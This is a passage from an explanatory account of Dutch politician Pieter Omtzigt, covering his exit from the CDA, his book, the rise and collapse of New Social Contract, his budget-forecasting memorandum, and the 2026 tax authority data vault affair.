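On the morning of 12 June, NL Times' *CDA leadership alludes to cutting ties with Omtzigt* (2021) relayed an RTL Nieuws report that leading figures in the party no longer saw a future with him. He resigned his membership that day. In a statement quoted by the magazine Linda, he said the leak had made it even harder for him to function within the CDA. He said he did not know who had leaked the memo, and he thought it should have stayed internal so that the party could discuss it.

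The television programme EenVandaag surveyed more than 2,600 CDA voters and 500 members after his resignation. Eighty percent of the voters sympathised with his decision, and 70% thought the leadership had done too little to keep him. The members mostly stayed loyal to the party.

Omtzigt kept his seat, as the constitution allows, and returned to the House on 15 September 2021 as a group of one, under the name "Member Omtzigt". Single-member groups are less marginal in the Dutch parliament than in many others. In the debate of 1 April, for instance, the Speaker had given each of the seventeen groups five minutes, including the three with a single member. Two years later, a House committee questioned Jorritsma, Ollongren and the former Speaker, Khadija Arib, about the note. Omtzigt was among the fourteen members present (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

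### *Een nieuw sociaal contract*

Before he left the CDA, Omtzigt had set out a programme in a book, *Een nieuw sociaal contract* ("A new social contract"), published on 23 February 2021, three weeks before the election. It contains an interview with him by the philosopher Welmoed Vlieger and edited versions of two lectures. Its two central chapters are an account of the benefits scandal and a list of ten proposals. By June the publisher had printed nearly 40,000 copies. Omtzigt said a Dutch politician's book usually sells between 500 and 10,000.

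Omtzigt concluded from the scandal, and from parliament's failure to prevent or quickly expose it, that the state lacked countervailing power, meaning institutions able to check and correct the cabinet. He wrote in his memo that the government had some 800 press officers, while the scientific council and the other advisory bodies together employed fewer than 100 people. Large reforms, such as the creation of a national police force, had passed both chambers without a report on what might go wrong. One of the ten proposals is for fewer press officers and more think tanks.

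Another proposal is a constitutional court. The Dutch constitution forbids judges to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional, which leaves that check to the politicians who pass them. A constitutional court could strike down a law that violated basic rights, but it is less clear that it would have saved the parents in the benefits scandal. Judges would have to be willing to use the power, and the Council of State had long sided with the tax authority.

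He also wanted regional elections for the House. His party later pointed to Sweden, where voters elect most members in regional districts and a smaller number of extra seats keeps the national result proportional. Dutch members would then answer to voters in their region and depend less on the party leaders who draw up a national list.

The book has a chapter on models, and the memo summarizes his objection in those months to the economic and environmental models that Dutch planning agencies use to calculate the effects of policy. Before an election, parties submit their manifestos to one of these agencies, the CPB, for costing. According to Omtzigt, the parties had started picking measures from the CPB's own publications, and governments kept choosing whatever did well in the models, first green certificates, then biomass and carbon storage, without tackling the underlying problem. He thought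 the agencies should test other people's plans, not define the choices. Even the Spies committee, which otherwise had little patience with him, advised the CDA to seek changes to the costing system or stop taking part.

These are economists' forecasting tools, not systems like the tax authority's risk-classification model. He was criticizing politicians who substitute a calculation for their own judgment, a natural complaint from an econometrician who had once overruled his own program's ranking.

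The third strand was social security in the broad sense of having enough to live on. Omtzigt complained that the state no longer defined a minimum income, so nobody could say whether the minimum wage, the state pension and benefits were sufficient. He had proposed raising the minimum wage by 10%.

Omtzigt insisted that the book was entirely in line with the CDA's story, and that nearly all ten points came from the party's manifesto or from its motions and amendments. He had left out one idea, on overturning a court ruling, because the manifesto committee had not adopted it. He had also deliberately avoided discussing the role of several CDA ministers in the scandal. He later ran against the CDA on what was, by his own account, largely its own programme. He had lost confidence that the party's leaders would carry it out.

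### Founding the party

Rutte's fourth cabinet fell in July 2023. Omtzigt founded New Social Contract on 19 August and announced it the next day in the regional newspaper *Tubantia*, three months before the election. The party's two main themes were good governance and social security, both drawn from his book, which topped the bestseller list that month. The party was more conservative on migration, and Omtzigt proposed separate admission rules for different groups of asylum seekers.

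He said he did not aim to lead the largest party, and that if it happened he would stay in the House and not become prime minister. By late September he no longer ruled the post out. He did rule out governing with the PVV, because he thought it did not meet the basic conditions of the rule of law. (The coalition talks after the election soon put that position to the test.)

NSC had only a few weeks to find candidates. It invited anyone who endorsed its principles to apply online, and about 2,400 people did. On 26 September it presented 44 candidates, among them a judge, a public prosecutor, a former ambassador and a pensions expert. Several had sat in parliament before, including Nicolien van Vroonhoven and Eddy van Hijum, both formerly of the CDA. Van Hijum also led the writing of the manifesto.

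Not all the appointments worked out. Onno Aerden was spokesman for a few hours on 12 September, until an old tweet resurfaced in which he had called the Farmer–Citizen Movement (BBB) a tumour in the democracy. On 2 October the chairman and co-founder, Hein Pieper, resigned after it emerged that someone had once accused him of abuse of power. This was awkward for a party whose first theme was good governance, though one would expect such problems in an organisation that had to vet so many people so quickly.

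### Twenty seats

On 22 November 2023, NSC came fourth with 1,343,287 votes (12.88%) and 20 seats. This was a strong result for a new party, but polls had put NSC first in late August. In March 2021, De Hond had polled a hypothetical Omtzigt party at 23 seats.

NSC drew voters from across the political spectrum, including the Socialist Party on the left and BBB, the PVV and JA21 on the right, according to the pollster I&O Research. In the August polls, 40% of its supporters came from BBB, itself a recent protest party, which lost more than a third of its support as a result. These figures date from NSC's peak and may not hold for the voters who stayed until November, but they suggest that many of its supporters were moving from one outlet for discontent to another and had no settled attachment to Christian democracy.

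The CDA fell from 15 seats to 5. A book published by Prometheus describes a painful silence at the party's election night gathering in The Hague when Omtzigt appeared on television. Even if every voter the CDA lost had gone to him, those voters would have accounted for only about half of his seats.

Omtzigt personally received 1,203,181 votes, about 90% of the party's total. The other candidates shared the remaining 140,106, an average of about 3,300 each, far below the threshold for winning a seat on preference votes. Nineteen colleagues, most of them new to national politics, won seats because of the votes cast for him. Omtzigt himself had needed preference votes to win a seat in 2012, when the CDA placed him low on its list.

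## Coalition, departure from parliament in 2025 and afterwards

Geert Wilders's PVV won 37 seats in November 2023. With the VVD, NSC and BBB it had a majority of 88 seats, but without NSC they had 68. The main alternative, a cabinet of the VVD, NSC, D66 and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, did not appeal to the VVD. Omtzigt had ruled out governing with the PVV, whose manifesto called for bans on mosques, the Koran and Islamic schools. On election night he said NSC was available to govern, but he would not begin ordinary coalition talks with Wilders.

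### From refusal to agreement

Ronald Plasterk, the informateur, dealt with the objection by having the four parties try to agree on a common baseline for protecting the constitution and basic rights before they discussed policy. On 8 January 2024 Wilders withdrew three bills that would have banned Islamic expressions, allowed suspected jihadist sympathisers to be detained without trial, and denied the vote to people with dual nationality.

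Omtzigt left the talks on 6 February, citing the public finances. He said that ministry documents, which he had received late, showed large setbacks, and that he would not make promises he knew to be empty. Wilders said he did not understand the decision, because they had been talking until that day. Omtzigt ruled out joining a normal majority or minority cabinet but offered to support one from outside. He preferred an extra-parliamentary cabinet.

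In such a cabinet, the parties in the House commit only to an outline agreement, and the ministers write the full programme. Kim Putters, the next informateur, recommended a version of this in March. All four party leaders would stay in the House, and Wilders gave up his claim to be prime minister. The parties presented their outline agreement on 16 May 2024. On 2 July a cabinet took office under Dick Schoof, a senior civil servant who belonged to no party.

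Omtzigt could cite the withdrawn bills, the baseline, and his members' freedom to vote against anything outside the agreement. He had also won commitments to a constitutional court and a regional electoral system, both proposed in his book. Opposition members called the arrangement a reversal, and the journalist Vrijsen used the word "capricious" in the title of a column about him. The critics had a good case, since four NSC ministers sat in cabinet with PVV ministers, which is hard to distinguish from governing with the PVV. Wilders had suspended his plans, as he had promised during the campaign, but had not renounced them.

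The conditions had some effect. Although Omtzigt had himself negotiated the outline agreement, it allowed the cabinet to use emergency powers to suspend parts of the asylum law without first asking parliament. NSC resisted this in the autumn of 2024, while Omtzigt was on leave, and the cabinet dropped the idea in October.

### Forecasts that err in one direction

In February 2024 Omtzigt complained of unexpected setbacks, but by December he was arguing that the state was regularly much better off than its forecasters expected. He made this argument in a private member's memorandum, a policy paper with proposed decisions for the House, dated 18 December. He wrote it with Folkert Idsinga, an NSC colleague who had been state secretary for taxation until that November.

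In *Realistisch ramen* ("realistic forecasting"), Omtzigt and Idsinga (2024) compared the government's September forecasts of the following year's budget balance with the actual results. All figures are percentages of GDP, and a minus sign means a deficit.

| Year | Forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −2.2 | −1.8 | +0.4 |
| 2016 | −1.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| 2017 | −0.5 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
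| 2018 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| 2019 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| 2020 | +0.2 | −4.3 | −4.5 |
| 2021 | −5.5 | −2.5 | +2.9 |
| 2022 | −2.4 | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| 2023 | −3.0 | −0.3 | +2.6 |

The result beat the forecast in eight years out of nine, the exception being the first year of the pandemic. From 2021 to 2023 the difference exceeded €20 billion a year. (Their text puts the recent errors as high as 3.3% of GDP, but nothing in their own table is above 2.9%.)

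Any forecast will be wrong, but a good one will be too high about as often as too low. These errors are noise, and they roughly cancel out over the years. Errors that keep going in the same direction are bias, and a forecaster who notices this can correct it by adding the usual error to the next forecast. If the direction of each year's error were a fair coin toss, at least eight of nine forecasts would be too pessimistic about 2% of the time.

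That calculation makes the case look stronger than it is. The years are not independent, because a forecast that starts from too low an estimate of this year's revenue will also be too low for next year. The average error also depends heavily on 2020. Over all nine years it is 1.0% of GDP, with a standard error of about 0.75, which does not rule out an unbiased forecast. Without 2020 it is 1.7%. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2025), the GroenLinks-PvdA member Van der Lee cited an expert group that found an average of 0.4% over twenty years. He put this at 0.5%, or about €5 billion a year, once 2024 was included. The bias is probably real, but over the longer period it is much smaller than the recent figures suggest.

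Their better evidence comes from the autumn revisions. The government publishes these with about a month of the year left, so bad luck is a less plausible explanation for errors in them than for errors in forecasts made before the year begins. The revisions were too pessimistic by 1.9% of GDP in 2020, 2.6% in 2021, 1.0% in 2022 and 1.5% in 2023. In the previous eight years, they were never off by more than 0.8%.

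#### Where the money came from

Omtzigt and Idsinga mainly blamed the revenue forecasts. Leaving aside changes in tax rates, one would expect tax revenue to grow about as fast as the economy in money terms. The government had forecast average growth of 4.3% for the economy but only 3.0% for revenue. For 2021 it expected the economy to grow by 5.0% and revenue to shrink by 0.6%. Revenue exceeded the forecast by €29.3 billion that year, €16.3 billion in 2022 and €19.1 billion in 2023.

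They proposed that revenue forecasts should follow the growth forecast unless the government first debated the reasons for a deviation with the House. By their own estimate, the gap between the two growth rates in 2023 was worth more than €10 billion, so the rule would have removed over half of that year's error. Some error would have remained because revenue rose by about 10% in 2023, while the government had forecast economic growth of 6.5%. Much of the explanation for such figures is high inflation, which few forecasters had expected to last.

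Ministries had also left about 4% of their budgets unspent in recent years, up from 1%, for reasons such as staff shortages in construction and slow deliveries to the armed forces. The unspent money came to some €18 billion, about as much as the revenue error in 2022 or 2023. Unplanned costs, such as shelter for Ukrainian refugees, used up part of the windfall.

Omtzigt also saw this as a question of parliament's power. In September the government presents a budget with almost no room for new spending, and members who want to spend more must find cuts elsewhere. The windfalls arrive later, when the cabinet has the initiative. He and Idsinga calculated that the House redirected only 0.3% to 0.5% of the budget. They wanted a parliamentary budget office. Parliament had about five full-time equivalent staff for budget support, compared with 230 at the US Congressional Budget Office.

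They also wrote that accurate forecasts had not reached the negotiators clearly or in time during the 2024 formation, and that better forecasts would have led to a different coalition agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the walkout, when he had feared that there was not enough money. He can consistently say that he lacked reliable figures both times, but the errors he complained of were in opposite directions.

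#### The minister's reply and the votes

The finance minister, Eelco Heinen of the VVD, replied on 5 March 2025 in *Kabinetsreactie op initiatiefnota Omtzigt en Idsinga over realistisch ramen* (Heinen, 2025). He shared the aim of better forecasts but refused to tie revenue to GDP. He wrote that some taxes follow a different trend from the economy, some respond to it late or not at all, and others have peculiarities in how the tax authority collects them. He added that a 2018 review had found the ministry's method better than a "naive" forecast.

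The naive forecast in that review repeated the latest known revenue, from two years earlier, so beating it does not show that the method would beat Omtzigt's rule. The review also came before the large errors. In the debate of 31 March, the VVD member Aukje de Vries said the expert group had recommended a compromise in which the ministry would use the GDP rule as a cross-check.

Heinen, the minister, had the stronger argument on evaluation. Omtzigt and Idsinga wrote that they could not find any evaluation by the forecasters of their own forecasts. Heinen answered that the CPB, the planning agency, regularly published analyses of its own accuracy and that outside experts reviewed it every three to five years. He thought a yearly check might lead forecasters to correct for chance errors. He left the decision on the budget office to parliament, but noted that the CPB, the Court of Audit and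 the government's audit service already did similar work independently.

In the debate, Flach of the Reformed Political Party (SGP) asked whether the aim was a clearer view of the finances or more money to spend. He said the national debt would look much worse if the House had spent every windfall. Grinwis of the ChristenUnie considered a recent cut in a tax credit a political choice and doubted that better forecasts would have prevented it.

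One of the memorandum's own predictions also turned out to be wrong. In November 2024 the European Commission forecast a Dutch deficit of 0.2% of GDP for that year, while the government forecast 1.5%. Omtzigt and Idsinga thought the Commission's figure was probably much more accurate. Van der Lee cited an actual deficit of 1.1%, which was closer to the government's forecast.

The House voted on the motions on 8 April, as the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Initiatiefnota-Omtzigt/Idsinga "Realistisch ramen"* (2025) records. It adopted one motion for an extra point in the year to decide on spending and another to divide windfalls between tax relief and investment. NSC voted against both, but supported a motion, signed by Omtzigt and Wilders among others, that gave the government until noon on 10 April to provide the latest figures for 2025. That motion passed, although Heinen's party, the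 VVD, voted against it. Nicolien van Vroonhoven of NSC postponed the vote on her motion for five more budget staff, a modest step towards the office in the memorandum.

### Departure

Omtzigt had taken leave in September 2024, two months after the cabinet took office, and returned part-time in November. On 18 April 2025, ten days after the votes, he announced that he was leaving politics because of burnout. Van Vroonhoven, who had stood in for him, became party leader. Omtzigt resigned his seat on 13 May and received a royal honour the same day.

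In his farewell letter, which the Tweede Kamer printed in its proceedings, Omtzigt discussed the benefits scandal, which had been his turning point, and the systems that politicians no longer understood. He then criticised the House itself. He wrote that it "explodes with motions of no confidence" over whether a minister or a deputy signs five royal honours, while nobody puts that energy into repairing the systems. He was referring to the PVV asylum minister Marjolein Faber, who had refused to sign honours for volunteers who helped asylum seekers. He did not mention that this dispute had arisen inside the coalition he had helped to form. He said such priorities had alienated him from politics, and that the poisonous climate in The Hague had also contributed to his departure.

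### The party without him

The PVV left the cabinet on 3 June 2025 in a dispute over asylum policy, and Schoof's government stayed on as a caretaker. On 22 August the foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp of NSC, resigned because his colleagues would not agree to further measures against Israel over the war in Gaza. NSC's other ministers also resigned. Eddy van Hijum, who had been minister of social affairs, replaced Van Vroonhoven as leader on 1 September.

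In the election of 29 October, NSC received 39,408 votes, or 0.37%, less than the 0.67% required for a single seat. The party had lost all of its seats and 97% of its voters in less than two years.

NSC was already losing voters while Omtzigt led it, so its reliance on him, though the simplest explanation for its decline, does not seem to be the only one. He had drawn about 90% of its votes in 2023. In the European election of June 2024 the party won under 4%, less than a third of its share seven months earlier. The comparison is rough because he was not a candidate and turnout was lower, but he had not yet gone on leave and Schoof's cabinet had not yet taken office. Voters had by then seen little of NSC except the formation, so the walkout and the agreement with Wilders are the most likely causes of the early losses. It is less clear which of the two drove voters away, since some wanted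 Omtzigt to stay away from the PVV and others wanted a right-wing cabinet quickly.

Trouble in office probably deepened NSC's decline. Idsinga resigned as state secretary on 1 November 2024 after questions about his shareholdings. Two weeks later Nora Achahbar, the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents in the benefits scandal, resigned over what she considered polarising language in the cabinet, and two NSC members left the House. The CDA recovered under Henri Bontenbal, rising from 5 seats to 18 in the October 2025 election. It again gave voters a sober Christian-democratic option, with more experience than NSC, and it had stayed out of the coalition with the PVV.

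Omtzigt's departure may explain why support for NSC collapsed. In 2025 the party's whole list drew less than a third of the votes that candidates other than Omtzigt had won in 2023. By 2026 NSC still existed, with 2,033 members and an acting chairman, but it had no seats in either chamber of the Dutch parliament and had lost its only seat in the European Parliament.

### The data vault

Omtzigt rejoined the public debate over the benefits scandal. On 15 April 2026 the government told parliament about a "data vault" at the tax authority containing millions of old files. Nobody had searched them for the parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, which reported in February 2024. That inquiry was a longer successor to the committee investigation that produced *Ongekend onrecht*.

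In an official report dated 6 July, the accountancy firm BDO (2026) reconstructed what had happened. In 2019 the tax authority was far behind with deleting old personal data, and European privacy law required it to act, so it moved old files into closed storage to sort later. A program chose the files by criteria such as age, without anyone judging their contents, and replaced each one with a small web page that had a link for requesting it back.

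When the inquiry demanded documents, staff searched for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. They skipped the web pages and so missed everything behind them. Staff could not search the whole vault at once, many employees did not know it existed, and they had no instructions to include it. Yet people inside the authority asked several times whether the search covered the vault. BDO found no reply in the documents and no resulting change to the search.

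According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Tijdlijn datakluis*, the government promised in July 2018, in answer to questions from Omtzigt, that the authority would comply with the privacy law by 25 May 2019. Officials set up the vault to meet that deadline. The government told parliament about the vault at the time, though few members can have realised what it meant for later requests.

#### The protest with Leijten

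On 21 July 2026 the weblog GeenStijl quoted a LinkedIn article in which Omtzigt wrote that officials cover things up by waiting for attention to fade and publishing reports during the recess (*Omtzigtman witheet over doofpot Toeslagenschandaal*, 2026). A week later he and Renske Leijten, his old ally from the Socialist Party, urged readers of *Trouw* not to let the finance ministry "get away with" its investigation, in an opinion piece titled *Laat Financiën niet wegkomen met dit onderzoek naar de achtergehouden datakluis* (2026).

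They explained their objections on 30 July in NPO Radio 1's *Omtzigt over de achtergehouden documenten toeslagenschandaal*. Omtzigt said the authorities had broken the open-government act, violated parliament's constitutional right to information, and "probably" committed a crime by withholding documents from the inquiry. Both objected that the ministry was commissioning research into itself. They wanted the House or the ombudsman to take charge of the research. They also wanted the criminal investigators who handle cases against officials to find out why the files had stayed hidden. The broadcaster introduced both as former members of parliament and mentioned no new post for Omtzigt.

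Whether there was a crime depends on intent. The unanswered questions inside the tax authority show that some staff saw the problem, which makes forgetfulness alone hard to believe. They do not show that anyone decided to keep the files from the inquiry, and the technical explanation for the failed search is plausible. BDO expressly drew no conclusions about anyone's conduct. According to written questions in the Tweede Kamer, the ministry did not "at this moment" assume intent.

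The delay after the rediscovery is harder to excuse. The Ministerie van Financiën later told parliament that officials had sent both responsible state secretaries a note dated 31 July 2025 about the vault, and that both had read it by 17 August. Parliament heard nothing for another eight months. The state secretaries were Tjebbe van Oostenbruggen of NSC and Sandra Palmen, whom NSC had put forward to succeed Achahbar. Palmen was the lawyer whose 2017 memo recommending compensation for the parents had been ignored. In the state secretaries' defence, officials did not confirm until the end of 2025 that the vault contained documents owed to the inquiry. Omtzigt had left parliament before the note was written.

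Palmen, who was still in office, and Eelco Eerenberg, the state secretary for finance, sent parliament the report on 10 July 2026. In their covering letter, *Datakluis* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), they admitted that the tax authority had not acted adequately and expressed regret. They counted about 25 million files in the vault, whereas BDO had reported 64 million, and did not explain the difference. They also announced an outside committee, led by former GroenLinks MP Senna Maatoug, which would start by 1 October. It would have access to everything it needed and could report directly to the House. This met part of Omtzigt and Leijten's objection, but the cabinet would still appoint the committee and set its task.

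Opposition parties took up the call for a criminal investigation in September. Nieuws.nl's *Twijfels in Kamer over onderzoek Financiën naar datakluis* (2026) reported that a group of victims had filed a complaint that week. The Socialist Party's leader, Jimmy Dijk, told the state secretaries that they should have asked for an investigation themselves.
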